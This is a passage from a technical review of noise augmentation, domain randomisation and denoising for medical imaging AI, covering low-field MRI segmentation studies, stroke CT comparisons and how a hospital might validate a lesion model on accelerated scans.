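Gains on simulated noise have so far carried over only partly to real scans from portable 64-millitesla (mT) machines. These machines provide a good test because several teams have scanned the same people on both a portable and a 3-tesla (3 T) hospital scanner. Models trained only on simulated images work on real 64 mT scans, but models tuned on as few as 20 real scans do better. One likely reason is that real low-field scans lose contrast and fine detail that common simulations keep, even when the simulated noise has the right strength.

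### Training on random images

Ordinary noise augmentation starts from a real scan and makes it worse. Domain randomisation starts from an outline and generates images so varied that a real scan should look like just another variation. Billot, Greve and colleagues (2021), in *SynthSeg*, used it to train a network that outlines brain regions on scans of any contrast and resolution. For each training example, the program does the following:

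1. It picks one of 1,020 brain maps, in which every voxel has a label such as "hippocampus" or "white matter", and rotates, stretches and bends it at random.
2. For each label, it draws a random average brightness between 0 and 255 and a random spread between 0 and 35. It then fills each voxel with a random value from that Gaussian distribution. The spread stands for both scanner noise and natural variation in the tissue.
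3. It adds a random bias field and changes the overall contrast.
4. It blurs the image, reduces it to slices of random thickness, spacing and direction, and interpolates it back to 1-millimetre voxels.
5. The network tries to recover the map from the image.

The program makes each image from its label map, so the labels always fit exactly and the network never trains on a real scan. Step 4 also smears the noise across neighbouring voxels, which makes it blotchier than the noise in ordinary Gaussian augmentation.

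On ordinary high-field scans, SynthSeg reached a Dice score of 0.88, against 0.91 for networks trained on real scans of the same kind. Its score fell by only 0.038 on average when the gap between slices grew from 1 to 7 millimetres. Making the simulated images more realistic lowered the score. Dice fell by 0.014 when Billot and colleagues retrained the network to imitate the resolution of each test set, and by 0.026 when they imitated both resolution and contrast. Reducing the largest spread from 35 to 25 made almost no difference, but reducing it to 15 and narrowing the brightness range further lowered Dice by 0.021. A narrow simulation probably does harm when it is slightly wrong, because real scans then fall outside it.

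None of those test scans came from a low-field scanner. *Quantifying white matter hyperintensity and brain volumes* adapts the method to portable machines with a model called WMH-SynthSeg, which outlines white matter lesions as well as brain regions. Its training images have noise and bias fields twice as strong as in the generator it builds on, and a quarter of them have the voxel size of a 64 mT scan. In 12 patients with multiple sclerosis, lesion volumes from 64 mT scans correlated at 0.85 with volumes from 3 T scans. The researchers tested the method with several of its parts removed, but did not test it without the stronger noise.

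Outlines that look plausible can also be systematically wrong. Islam, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *AI improves consistency in regional brain volumes*, ran SynthSeg+, a later version of SynthSeg, on 64 mT and 3 T scans of the same 50 healthy people. On average, total volume inside the skull differed by less than 1% and white matter volume by less than 2%. Earlier studies described in *Ultra-low-field brain MRI morphometry* also found good agreement for tissue volumes. But in the 2025 study, the hippocampus measured 16% smaller on the 64 mT scans, the pallidum (a small structure deep in the brain) 38% smaller, and the lateral ventricles 54% larger. A shrinking hippocampus and growing ventricles are typical signs of dementia, so comparing an old 3 T scan with a new portable 64 mT scan could make a healthy person look ill.

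*UltimateSynth* (Adams, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) randomised the scanner settings instead of the brightness. The team measured how quickly the magnetic signal recovers and fades in the brain tissue of healthy volunteers, then calculated how bright each tissue would look under a huge range of settings. On 150,000 images from this simulator, their network reached a Dice score of 0.83, against 0.76 for SynthSeg. On 160 real scans of ten people, taken on several scanners, the gap was much smaller, 0.864 against 0.850. The test on real scans measured agreement between scans of the same person, so the two gaps are not strictly comparable, but a network is likely to have an advantage on images from the simulator it was trained on.

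The team also ran both networks on 2,030 real scans from a 0.3-tesla machine. With their network, the volume of a brain region varied by 3.8% between scans of the same person, about 3 percentage points less than with SynthSeg. This shows that their network's measurements were more stable, but not whether they were more accurate.

### Simulated training against 20 real scans

Thommana, Donnay and colleagues (2026), in *Portable Ultra-Low Field MRI Deep-Learning Algorithms for White Matter Lesion Segmentation*, compared models trained on simulated and real images. They scanned 104 adults with known or suspected multiple sclerosis at 64 mT and 3 T on the same day. Two raters outlined the lesions they could see on the 64 mT scans, using the 3 T scans to rule out false ones. They used 20 patients for training and 84 for testing.

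MIMoSA is a lesion-outlining program developed for 3 T scans. PLAn is an nnU-Net that the team first trained on the 3 T scans of the 20 training patients, downsampled to the voxel size of the 64 mT scans, and then tuned on the same patients' 64 mT scans. The team ran MIMoSA and WMH-SynthSeg without retraining them. The figures for lesions found and false lesions are medians per patient, and the share found is calculated only from lesions that the raters had marked on the 64 mT scans.

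| Model | Training images | Mean Dice | Lesions found | False lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMoSA | Real 3 T scans | 0.24 | 71% | 82 |
| WMH-SynthSeg | Synthetic images | 0.30 | 67% | 10 |
| nnU-Net | 20 real 64 mT scans | 0.41 | 50% | 0 |
| PLAn | 3 T scans, then 20 real 64 mT scans | 0.50 | 60% | 1 |

WMH-SynthSeg produced far fewer false lesions than MIMoSA, so its synthetic training probably prepared it somewhat for low-field scans. It also found more of the real lesions than nnU-Net did. But it still marked many false lesions, particularly around the ventricles, and a model trained on just 20 real scans had better overlap. Its lesion volumes had a correlation of 0.69 with the reference volumes, compared with 0.90 for PLAn.

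The comparison does not show how much simulated noise helps, because the models differ in much more than the noise used in training. WMH-SynthSeg was not designed for multiple sclerosis. nnU-Net and PLAn trained on outlines by the same two raters who drew the test outlines, so they could pick up the raters' habits, such as where to end a blurry lesion. They also trained on scans from the same machine and hospital as the test scans. In addition, nnU-Net's default training recipe includes noise.

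nnU-Net and PLAn are easier to compare because they share a network design and the same 20 low-field scans. Training first on degraded 3 T scans raised the mean Dice by 0.09 without adding any patients. Good scans degraded by simple methods can therefore be useful alongside real low-quality ones.

In *Segmenting infant brains across magnetic fields*, Zalevskyi, Bulut and colleagues (2025) trained networks to outline deep brain structures, using domain randomisation with simulated motion, ghosting and k-space spikes. They tested the networks on scans from 64 mT scanners in South Africa, Uganda and Pakistan. The networks were not competitive until the team tuned them on real 64 mT scans. Tuning lowered the best hippocampus model's combined error score from 1.24 to 0.12.

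The infant study also found that in at least 23 of 79 training cases, the outlines used as labels did not line up with the anatomy. Experts had drawn the outlines on high-field scans, and the collection's makers had copied them onto the 64 mT scans of the same infants. If the test labels have the same fault, a model's correct outlines can be scored as errors, and some of the apparent gap between simulated and real performance comes from the labels.

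Training on simulated scans carried over well in *ULF-Synth* (Musah, Calcagno and colleagues, 2026). The researchers simulated 64 mT versions of children's 1.5-tesla scans, with uneven brightness, signal decay, noise, a loss of fine detail and skipped k-space lines. They trained a network to recover the originals from these versions and applied it to 79 real 64 mT scans. A segmentation network trained on the enhanced scans had an average Dice score of 0.763, against 0.711 for one trained on the raw scans. The spread of scores halved, which suggests fewer complete failures. However, the segmentation networks still learned from real 64 mT scans with real labels, so the simulation did not replace real training data.

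### What the simulations leave out

Khole, Handa and colleagues (2026), in *You Cannot Recover What Was Never Measured*, measured how much detail a 64 mT scan contains. They aligned each person's 64 mT and 3 T scans only by shifting and rotating them, because warping could create false agreement. They then split both scans into layers of detail, from broad shapes to fine texture, and calculated the correlation between the scans in each layer. The correlation is high for broad shapes and falls as the detail gets finer. The scale at which it drops below a standard threshold is roughly the finest detail that the two scans share. They also compared scans of different people to see how much agreement arises just because all brains are similar.

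In one collection of eight people, the limit was about 3.2 millimetres, measured as the width of a single bright or dark band in a striped pattern. The voxels measure 1.6 millimetres within a slice, so in principle the image could show bands about half as wide. In a second collection of 11 people, the limit was 4.8 millimetres (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 9.4). This value is less reliable because it falls outside the range in which the team had checked its method against known answers.

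Khole and colleagues then degraded the 3 T scans with standard methods, lowering them to the resolution of a 64 mT scan and adding Rician noise until their SNR matched that of the real 64 mT scans. In the first collection, these simulated scans kept detail down to about 2.0 millimetres, 1.2 millimetres finer than the real ones. Also matching the brightness of each tissue to the real scans only reduced the gap to 0.9 millimetres. Matching the noise level is therefore not enough, because a model trained on such images can learn to rely on features 2 or 3 millimetres wide that a real 64 mT scan mostly does not show.

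Distortion could explain part of the gap, because low-field scanners bend the image in ways that shifting and rotating cannot correct. The team calculated that a 1-millimetre misalignment changes the measured limit by about 0.24 millimetres. If the effect grows in proportion, the misalignment would have to be 4 or 5 millimetres to explain the whole gap.

Low-field scanners also change the contrast between tissues. The brightness of a tissue depends on how quickly its signal recovers and fades, which varies with the strength of the magnetic field. Two tissues that look clearly different at 3 T may look similar at 64 mT. By the detectability formula from the section on training, halving a lesion's contrast makes it as hard to see as doubling the noise. If a real scan has half the contrast and the simulation copies only its noise, the lesion is twice as visible in training as in use.

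Gao, Dvornek and colleagues (2026), in *Subject-Specific Low-Field MRI Synthesis via a Neural Operator*, compared simulators using 23 people scanned at both high and low field. One simulator, which adds noise and smoothing, did not reproduce the change in contrast. Their own simulator is a network that learned both contrast and noise from 13 or 14 real pairs of scans. They used each simulator to make extra training data for a network that enhances low-field images, then tuned that network on 13 real pairs. The table gives the PSNR of the enhanced images for the two standard types of MRI contrast, T1 and T2.

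| Training data | PSNR, T1 (decibels) | PSNR, T2 (decibels) |
|---|---|---|
| Real pairs only | 30.1 | 29.3 |
| Plus simulated noise and smoothing | 30.4 | 29.4 |
| Plus simulated contrast, little noise | 30.1 | 29.3 |
| Plus simulated contrast and noise | 30.6 | 30.0 |

Simulating both contrast and noise helped most. The gains are small, though, and the team did not test segmentation or diagnosis.

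Some tasks need the simulated noise to be almost exactly right. Karat and colleagues trained models to estimate tissue properties from diffusion MRI, and found that setting the noise level in the training data 10 or 20% too high or too low biased the estimates, especially at low SNR. They also used real scans of one brain to compare estimates from a single scan (SNR about 9) with estimates from an average of four scans (SNR about 24). The model trained on realistic noise gave the most similar estimates for the two. Using a different type of model made little difference.

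This differs from SynthSeg's success with unrealistic training images because the two tasks use brightness differently. A segmentation model finds outlines from where the brightness changes, so it can learn from a wide range of brightness and noise levels. But a tissue estimate depends on the brightness itself, so any shift caused by the wrong noise level directly changes the estimate.

### Lesions the scan does not show

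Training cannot recover a finding that left no trace in the scan. Thommana and colleagues checked 126 lesions from five patients, all visible at 3 T, and found that raters had marked 46 of the roughly 60 lesions larger than 50 microlitres on the 64 mT scans, but only 5 of the 66 smaller ones. A round lesion of 50 microlitres is about 4.5 millimetres wide. It fills 50 voxels in the 3 T scan but only about three and a half in the 64 mT scan, where a voxel measures roughly 1.7 by 1.7 by 5 millimetres. The sample is small, and a more sensitive reader might find a few more, but many of the smaller lesions were probably invisible at 64 mT.

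The risk comes when a developer trains a model on 64 mT scans with labels from 3 T scans, or on simulated low-field scans with the original labels. As with lesions hidden by simulated noise, the model then learns to guess where invisible lesions are from how common lesions are at each spot. If 60% of patients have an invisible lesion at a certain spot next to the ventricles, a model with a cut-off of 0.5 draws one there in everyone, including the 40% without one. At a spot where only 5% of patients have a lesion, it never draws one. Such guesses can raise the average score on similar patients, but they don't show whether a particular patient has a lesion. They are especially unhelpful for monitoring multiple sclerosis, where doctors need to know whether a new lesion has appeared.

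Khole and colleagues found the same kind of guessing in networks that make 64 mT scans look like 3 T scans. They compared each enhanced image with the person's own 3 T scan and with a stranger's. Fine detail that matches the stranger's scan as well as the person's own is not specific to that person. They tested four people who were not in the training data, but only two people's scans passed all the checks, including those on alignment.

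In all four cases, the fine detail matched the person's own scan no better than the stranger's. In one case, the raw 64 mT scan matched the person's own 3 T scan better than the stranger's for bands wider than about 2.5 millimetres. The enhanced image did so only for bands wider than about 8 millimetres, so the network lost real information while adding convincing detail. For two of the people, the network invented similar detail on every run, so agreement between runs would not have exposed the error.

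Thommana and colleagues reduced the risk of guessing by training and testing nnU-Net on lesions that the raters had marked on the 64 mT scans. But this also teaches the model to leave out lesions that only the 3 T scan shows. Even a model that copied the raters perfectly would have found only 51 of the 126 lesions. It would still give a useful estimate of the total amount of disease, because the raters' lesion volumes from the two scanners had a correlation of 0.96.

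## Is it better to remove the noise first?

A denoising network can clean a scan before it goes to a model trained on slow, full-dose scans. This is worth trying when nobody can retrain the model or when the scan is extremely noisy. If a developer can train the model on noisy images, the evidence so far shows no clear gain from adding a denoiser.

The main advantage of removing noise first is that one denoiser can serve every AI tool, whereas a hospital with ten tools would otherwise need ten retrained models for a faster protocol. Radiologists can also read the cleaned images, while noise training helps only the models. Training a denoiser doesn't require outlines or diagnoses, so developers can use far more scans than they could for a segmentation model. However, any mistake the denoiser makes reaches every tool and the radiologist.

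Denoising cannot add information about the patient. It can erase a small finding, and its output may look unlike the images the model was trained on.

### What cleaning can and cannot add

The first objection rests on the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about its source. Any rule for diagnosing from the cleaned image can also be used on the noisy one by cleaning it first, so the best possible rule for the noisy image is at least as good as the best rule for the cleaned one.

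Suppose a noisy scan shows a bright spot, a faint smudge or nothing at a certain place, with these frequencies:

| What the noisy scan shows | 100 patients with a lesion | 100 patients without |
|---|---|---|
| Bright spot | 50 | 5 |
| Faint smudge | 30 | 15 |
| Nothing | 20 | 80 |

The best rule is to call both spots and smudges lesions, which is correct for 160 of the 200 patients. If a denoiser removes the smudges as noise, the best remaining rule is correct for only 145.

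Suppose a model was trained only on clean scans, with no smudges, and classifies a smudge as normal. It is right for 145 patients. A denoiser that sharpens smudges into bright spots would raise that to 160, the same as the best rule. The gain comes from a general fact the model lacked, that a smudge usually means a lesion, and not from new information about these patients.

Real models are always imperfect in this way, because they learn from a limited number of scans. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (2025) considers a two-class problem and a classifier that approaches the best possible rule as its training set grows. It proves that, for any finite training set, some form of processing before classification improves accuracy. The theorem guarantees only that a helpful step exists, so a particular denoiser may not help.

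In *Assessing the Impact of Deep Neural Network-based Image Denoising*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2021) tested whether denoising helps or hurts detection, using simulated nuclear medicine images whose true content they knew exactly. Each image had a random lumpy background, and half also had a faint blob at a known position. The team trained denoisers of 3 to 13 layers on 20,000 noisy images paired with their noise-free originals, then measured how well several detection programs could tell whether the blob was there.

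Deeper denoisers did better on the usual image-quality scores. Structural similarity to the noise-free image rose from 0.37 before denoising to 0.94 with three layers and 0.95 with 13. But a 10-layer detection network that approximated the best possible rule did worse on denoised images than on noisy ones, and its performance fell further as the denoiser got deeper. Denoiser depth hardly affected two detectors that use only simple statistics, so a test with a crude detector could miss this decline.

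In a simplified denoiser that could be analysed layer by layer, one detector's AUROC stayed at 0.638 until the last layer, where it fell to 0.616 for the deepest network. That layer merges 32 internal images into one output image, which loses some of the evidence for the blob. Detectability fell more for small blobs than for large ones, with no measurable loss for the largest. Li, Zhou and colleagues trained these denoisers to minimise the average squared error over all pixels, so a blob covering a few pixels barely affects that error.

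Denoising did help in one case, where a shallow detection network did better on images cleaned by a three-layer denoiser than on the noisy originals. The benefit disappeared when either network was deeper. The task was much simpler than reading a scan, since the blob never changed shape or position, but the experiments show that a denoiser can improve the picture while harming the diagnosis.

### SNRAware on other scans and scanners

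SNRAware, whose noise recipe is described in the section on simulation, is one of the most thoroughly tested MRI denoisers. Xue and colleagues trained it on 96,605 film series of the beating heart from 3-tesla scanners and tested it on other kinds of scans from 1.5-tesla scanners.

The first test used fast heart films from ten patients at R = 5. The contrast-to-noise ratio, here the difference in brightness between blood and heart muscle divided by the noise, rose 6.5-fold, from 7.7 to 49.7. The second test used perfusion scans from five patients, in which a contrast agent passes through the heart and changes its brightness from beat to beat. The training films contained no such changes, but the ratio still rose 2.9-fold, from 20.0 to 57.4. A version trained without g-factor maps did about as well on the perfusion scans, reaching 56.6, probably because the g-factor averaged only 1.9 in them,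 against about 4 in the fast films. One brain scan and one spine scan also looked cleaner, and contrast between grey and white matter seemed unchanged, but a single scan of each shows little more than that the network can run on them.

These figures measure how steady the output is. Xue and colleagues had no clean reference for the fast scans, so they added a fixed amount of noise to each input 64 times and recorded how much the denoised result varied. A network that ignored its input and always produced the same heart image would get a perfect score. The network raised blood SNR 5.2-fold on the fast films, which would take about 27 times the scan time to achieve by measuring for longer. It does this by combining neighbouring pixels and frames and by using what it learned about hearts, which can be wrong for an unusual patient. The study did not test radiologists' diagnoses or the accuracy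 of another model on the cleaned images.

Guallart-Naval, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *High-resolution ultra-low-field MRI with SNRAware denoising*, applied a larger network of the same family, with 329 million weights, to scans from 88, 72 and 47 millitesla scanners without retraining it. The apparent SNR rose from 4.8 to 55.5 in a knee scan at 88 millitesla, and from 2.3 to 49.0 in a brain scan at 47 millitesla. These figures may overstate the improvement, because the team divided the brightness of a patch of tissue by the noise in the empty background, and a denoiser can flatten the background more than the tissue.

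Three knee scans with different voxel sizes show how misleading this measure can be:

| Voxel width | Apparent SNR before | Apparent SNR after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mm | 17.2 | 29.6 |
| About 1.5 mm | 8.0 | 42.5 |
| 1 mm | 5.0 | 54.4 |

The noisiest scan had the highest SNR after denoising. Guallart-Naval and colleagues suggest this happened because fine voxels are closer to the sharp hospital images the network trained on. That may be right, but a hospital cannot judge how far to trust the output from a score that rises as the input gets worse.

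A test object with fine grids gives a better idea of how much detail survives denoising. The team scanned it once in good conditions and once with a power supply next to the receiver coil, which raised the noise about fivefold. After denoising, the apparent SNR was 378 for the first scan and 72 for the second. The grids were visible in the first image but largely indistinct in the second, even though 72 is higher than the SNR of the denoised knee or brain. The denoiser also left a stripe of electrical interference in place. It worked less well when the noise was three times stronger or weaker than the level it was set for, so a hospital would have to calibrate the noise of each scan before denoising it.

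To look for lost anatomy, the researchers subtracted each cleaned image from its input and examined the difference. It looked like noise, and its correlation with the cleaned image was 0.02 for the knee and 0.05 for the brain. They also found no sign of invented detail. However, the correlations are averages over whole volumes, so erasing one small lesion would hardly change them.

They also compared one slice of the brain scan with 3-tesla images of the same person, using mutual information, which measures how well a pixel's brightness in one image predicts its brightness in the other. Denoising raised it from about 0.07 bits to 0.68. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality because the measure treats each pixel alone, and a denoiser can combine evidence from neighbouring pixels into one. Comparing the slice with a stranger's 3-tesla scan as well, as Khole and colleagues did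 for other networks, would have shown how much of the agreement comes from all brains being alike. A study is under way in which radiologists read such images without knowing how they were made.

### Learning from real noise

SNRAware depends on simulated noise. Another way to train a denoiser is to scan the same person twice and ask the network to predict the second noisy scan from the first. This is called Noise2Noise, and it works because the noise in the second scan is unpredictable. If the true signal is s and the second scan is s plus independent noise with mean zero and variance σ², then

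average of (prediction − second scan)² = average of (prediction − s)² + σ²

The network cannot reduce the noise variance σ², so the prediction with the lowest error is the best estimate of the clean signal s, even though no clean image was available. This requires the two scans to line up and the noise to average to zero. Noise in magnitude images does not average to zero, so a network trained on them would learn the Rician mean instead of s.

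Rassmann, Kügler and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Real-World MRI Denoising*, built a denoiser called YADO on this principle. Few archives contain repeated scans, so the team trained a second network, a "re-noiser", to produce a noisy partner for a scan that has no repeat. The re-noiser improved results on datasets the denoiser had not seen. Across 14 test conditions, YADO beat 17 other methods and matched the image quality of averaging several independent scans.

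That is a demanding benchmark, because averaging uses real extra measurements. But given the results of Li, Zhou and colleagues, equal image quality may not mean equal diagnostic value. Denoising a single scan adds no information about the patient, unlike averaging several scans. Rassmann, Kügler and Reuter (2026) publicly released the network weights as *Pre-trained model weights for YADO*, so other groups can test how denoising affects a segmentation model. A re-noiser might also be useful for noise augmentation, since it learns its noise from real scans.

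### A direct comparison on stroke CT

Ghosal, Ghosal and Lou (2026), in *Image-Domain Poisson-Perturbation Robustness of Ischemic Core/Penumbra—Bearing NCCT Slice Classification*, compared the two approaches on the same task, detecting whether a CT slice of the head contained a stroke lesion. The scans came from 112 stroke patients, ten of whom, with 809 slices, formed the test set. The score was average precision, which summarises how precise a model's positive calls are as it catches more of the lesions. Guessing would score about 0.30 here.

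In the first experiment, Ghosal and colleagues gave an existing classifier noisy slices, either directly or after an existing denoiser had cleaned them. A higher setting means milder noise.

| Noise setting | Direct | Denoised first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (strongest noise) | 0.694 | 0.788 |
| 5 | 0.887 | 0.797 |
| 10 | 0.897 | 0.583 |
| 20 | 0.901 | 0.520 |
| 40 (mildest noise) | 0.881 | 0.509 |

Denoising helped only at the strongest noise, and the difference there is small for a sample of ten patients. The cleaned images were closest to the originals at the mildest noise, with a PSNR of 40.9 decibels, but the classifier did worst on them. On 52 patients from another collection, denoising was again clearly worse at every noise level except the strongest.

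The classifier may have done worse on denoised scans because it was trained on noisy ones, which is at least as likely as the denoiser having erased the strokes. On the second collection, its AUROC was 0.47 on the original scans, no better than guessing, and between 0.64 and 0.75 after the team added noise. A classifier that needs noise to work was probably trained on noisy images, though the records of its training are lost. If so, the experiment shows what happens when a denoiser makes scans less like the images a model was trained on. It is weak evidence about models trained on clean scans, which are the ones denoising is meant to help.

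The second experiment avoids this problem because the team trained every network itself on noisy slices from 92 patients, starting from a classifier that had learned only from ordinary photographs. One network classified the noisy slice directly, which is the simplest form of noise training. Another had a denoiser in front of the classifier, trained together with it. A third was also trained to preserve lesion edges while denoising. Over five training runs each, the average precision was 0.861 for direct classification, 0.840 for joint denoising and 0.856 for the version that preserved edges.

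The difference between the first two is −0.021, with a 95% interval from −0.063 to 0.019, so denoising could plausibly lower performance by six points or raise it by two. Direct classification was ahead in four of the five runs, though in one of those by less than 0.001. With ten test patients, the study can rule out a large benefit from this kind of joint training but cannot show that it does harm.

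The noise is another weakness. Ghosal and colleagues added it to the finished images, independently in each pixel, so it had none of the streaks or grain of real low-dose CT. It was also extremely strong. If the brightest bone in a slice measures 2,000 Hounsfield units (the CT brightness scale) and the brain about 35, even the mildest setting adds noise of about 42 units to the brain, roughly ten times that of an ordinary head CT. An early stroke darkens the brain by only a few units. Yet the direct classifier scored 0.861 at the strongest noise and 0.858 at the mildest. One possible reason is that it relied partly on the slice's height in the head, since strokes are more common at some levels. If so, noise was not limiting its score, and a denoiser could do little to improve it.

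### Choosing one approach, or both

For a developer who has the training data and can retrain, noise training is the simpler choice. It leaves the evidence in the image intact, which matters most for small findings because denoisers are most likely to remove them. The stroke comparison gives no reason to expect a joint denoiser to do better. If the hospital has even a few labelled scans from the new protocol, tuning on them, as with the 20 real low-field scans in the previous section, probably helps more than either method alone.

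A hospital cannot retrain a locked commercial model, so of the two methods it can use only denoising. It makes sense to denoise only the scans that are too noisy for the model. The curves from Wu's heart experiment show that a model trained on clean scans can keep nearly all its accuracy down to a moderate SNR. Denoising scans above that level would gain almost nothing and could produce images unlike those the model was trained on.

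The case for denoising first is strongest when labelled scans are few and the noise is severe. A network trained on 92 labelled patients has to learn both what strokes look like and how to handle noise, while a denoiser can learn to handle noise from tens of thousands of unlabelled series. The classifier should then train on denoised images, so that it learns their unusual smoothness. The ULF-Synth study gives some support for this, since its segmentation network did better when trained on enhanced low-field scans than on raw ones.

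One way to combine the methods is to add simulated noise to good scans, run the hospital's own denoiser on them, and train the model on the results with the original labels. This suits scanners that denoise every image anyway, because the model learns from the errors the denoiser leaves behind. But if the denoiser has erased a lesion, the lesion's label would still teach the model to guess.

A denoiser can also help when it is used only during training. *Ditch the Denoiser* (2025) describes networks trained first on denoised photographs and then on noisy ones. They classified noisy photographs better than networks trained on noisy ones throughout, and they needed no denoiser after training. The photographs showed everyday objects, and some were so noisy that a person could barely recognise them, so the size of the gain may be different for scans.

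Alternatively, the model can receive the noisy and the denoised image side by side. This keeps all the information in the noisy original, and the network can learn when to rely on the denoised copy. Ghosal and colleagues did not include this version. Adding it to a larger trial with real low-dose scans would take little extra work, as would adding a classifier trained on clean images with a denoiser in front of it.

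## What should be checked before a model is used on faster scans?

A hospital should check whether its new scans fall within the range of quality the model was trained on, and then test the model on patients scanned with both the old and the new protocol. No US or EU rule specifies such a test, so the hospital and the manufacturer have to design it themselves.

Suppose a hospital uses a model to outline white matter lesions on brain MRI. It wants to shorten the scan by raising the acceleration factor R from 2 to 4 and keep using the same model. The numbers below are invented for this example.

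### Measure the new scans

To measure noise, the hospital scans the same person twice in a row with the same settings and subtracts one image from the other. The anatomy cancels out, leaving the noise of both scans, which is √2 times the noise of one. If the difference has a standard deviation of 14 in the white matter, the noise is about 10. If the average brightness there is 300, the SNR is 30. This method works even where the noise varies across the image, so the hospital can measure several regions, including the centre of the brain. Movement between the two scans leaves bright edges in the difference, which inflate the noise estimate.

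The measured SNR can be checked against the formula for fast scans. If the g-factor in the white matter rises from 1.1 to 1.4, the SNR should fall to (1.1 × √2) / (1.4 × √4) = 56% of its old value, or about 17. A much lower measurement suggests that another setting has changed, while a much higher one suggests that the scanner's software is removing noise. If it is much higher, the hospital should measure again with that software switched off, if the scanner allows it, because a denoised image can have a high SNR even when the scanner recorded little signal.

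The voxel size stored with the image may be smaller than the size the scanner recorded, because many scanners interpolate to a finer grid. The protocol lists the recorded size. A round lesion 5 millimetres wide fills about 22 voxels of 1 by 1 by 3 millimetres, but only about 13 if the slices are 5 millimetres thick. The hospital should also compare the contrast between lesions and their surroundings, because a shorter protocol often changes the timing settings that control it.

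### Compare them with the training range

Suppose the manufacturer says it used nnU-Net's default noise augmentation, which adds noise of up to 0.32 times the standard deviation of the scan's brightness. The noise in this hospital's white matter has risen from 10 to 18. Independent noises add by their squares, so the extra noise is √(18² − 10²), or about 15. If the standard deviation of the scan's brightness is 60, the extra noise is 0.25 times that, which is within the training range, but only about 6% of the training patches had that much added noise or more.

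In the centre of the brain, where the g-factor is higher, the noise might be 26. The extra noise would then be 24, or 0.40 on the same scale, which is more than was ever added in training. Both results assume that the training scans were about as noisy as the hospital's old ones. They show where to look for missed lesions, but they don't prove that the model will work in one region and fail in the other.

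Manufacturers of commercial models may not publish their training recipe, but the hospital can ask which field strengths, voxel sizes, acceleration factors and reconstruction software the training scans covered. It can also add noise to some of its old scans until they match the SNR of the new ones, then run the model on them. This test can reveal a failure without scanning anyone. If the model passes, the hospital still needs to test it on real pairs of standard and fast scans of the same people, which are stronger evidence than simulated noise.

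### Scan the same patients both ways

Each patient in the test should have the standard and fast scans in one visit, because lesions can change between visits. The order of the scans should be random, since people tire and tend to move more towards the end. The hospital should invite patients as they arrive instead of choosing those with obvious lesions, and it should include people without lesions so that it can count false detections.

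Radiologists then outline the lesions with both scans in view and record which ones they can see on the fast scan alone. Retraining cannot recover a lesion that is invisible on the fast scan, as with the small lesions that portable scanners miss, so the hospital has to decide whether the protocol itself is acceptable. If radiologists can see the lesion but the model misses it, noise training or tuning on the new scans may help.

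The hospital should compare the results by lesion size. Suppose the model finds 76 of 80 large lesions on the slow scans and 75 on the fast ones, and 104 of 160 small lesions on the slow scans and 84 on the fast ones. Overall sensitivity falls by about 9 points, from 75% to 66%, but it falls by only about 1 point for large lesions and by 12.5 for small ones. If the hospital checked only that overall sensitivity fell by less than 10 points, it would not notice that the model misses nearly half of the small lesions on fast scans.

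### How many patients are enough?

In a paired test, the informative lesions are those the model finds on only one of the two scans. Let s be the share of lesions it finds only on the slow scan and f the share it finds only on the fast one. The drop in sensitivity is s − f. For an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5% significance level,

lesions needed ≈ 7.84 × (s + f) / (s − f)²

where 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the standard normal values for those two percentages. If s is 15% and f is 5%, the drop is 10 points and the test needs 7.84 × 0.20 / 0.01, or about 157 lesions.

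But if a patient moves during the fast scan, the model may miss several lesions at once. As with slices from one patient, the hospital therefore has to multiply this number by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is now the number of lesions per patient and ρ is the correlation between their results. The table below shows how many patients the test needs if each has eight lesions, four of them small, ρ is 0.2, and one lesion in five changes between the scans.

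| Drop to detect | Lesions counted | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | All | 48 |
| 10 points | Small only | 63 |
| 5 points | All | 189 |
| 5 points | Small only | 251 |

Detecting a drop half as large takes four times as many patients. The model's results for small lesions probably change more often between scans, so detecting a drop for those lesions would take even more. Using the same patients for both protocols still greatly reduces the number needed. With different patients on each protocol, detecting a fall from 80% to 70% would take about 87 patients in each group, or 174 in all, under the same assumptions.

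### Set the limit in advance

Before scanning the first patient, the hospital should write down the largest loss of accuracy it would accept, because once the results are in, it is easy to decide that whatever loss occurred is tolerable. The limit depends on how the hospital uses the model. A radiologist who reads every scan in full can catch some of the model's misses, so the hospital may accept a larger loss there than in a tool that decides which scans a radiologist reads first. Small lesions and false lesions per patient need separate limits.

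The hospital should accept the new protocol only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the loss lies below the limit. A finding of "no significant difference" is not enough, because a small test will usually produce that result. With 20 patients, the test above could reliably detect only a drop of about 15 points. If the fast scan truly causes no loss, 48 patients give an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of 10 points. If the true loss is 5 points, the hospital needs about 189 patients to show that it is less than 10.

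A brain examination usually includes several MRI sequences, and the lesion model may use only one or two of them. If the model fails the test on faster scans, the hospital can still keep those sequences at the old speed and shorten the rest.

### Automatic checks on each scan

Even if the new protocol passes, individual scans can be poor because a patient moved or a coil failed. An automatic quality check examines each scan before it goes to the model. If the check flags a scan, the radiographer can repeat it while the patient is still in the scanner, or a radiologist can read it without the model's outlines.

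These checks work in three main ways. Rule-based checks calculate measures such as SNR and sharpness and flag a scan when a measure crosses a fixed limit. Classical machine-learning checks use the same kind of measures but learn from examples how to combine them. Deep-learning checks take the image itself as input.

In *Automatic detection of simulated artifacts on T1w magnetic resonance images* (October 2026), Hendriks, Jansen and colleagues compared all three. They added blurring, ghosting, motion or noise to 1,000 good brain scans at ten severities, which gave 40,000 degraded images. The rule-based and classical methods used 62 quality measures. They scored each method by Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), so a check that flags scans at random scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

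Deep learning scored between 0.83 and 0.97 across the four defects. The other methods did about as well on severe defects, scoring at least 0.75, but scored no more than 0.15 on subtle ghosting and noise. A score of 0.15 could mean, for example, that a check catches 20% of the degraded scans and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. That is a serious weakness for a hospital with a faster protocol, which should expect a moderate increase in noise.

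However, all the defects were simulated, and the deep-learning checks were trained on the same kinds of defect they were tested on. This probably inflated their scores, as it did for the classifiers in MedMNIST-C. The checks may do worse on the uneven, blotchy noise of real accelerated scans.

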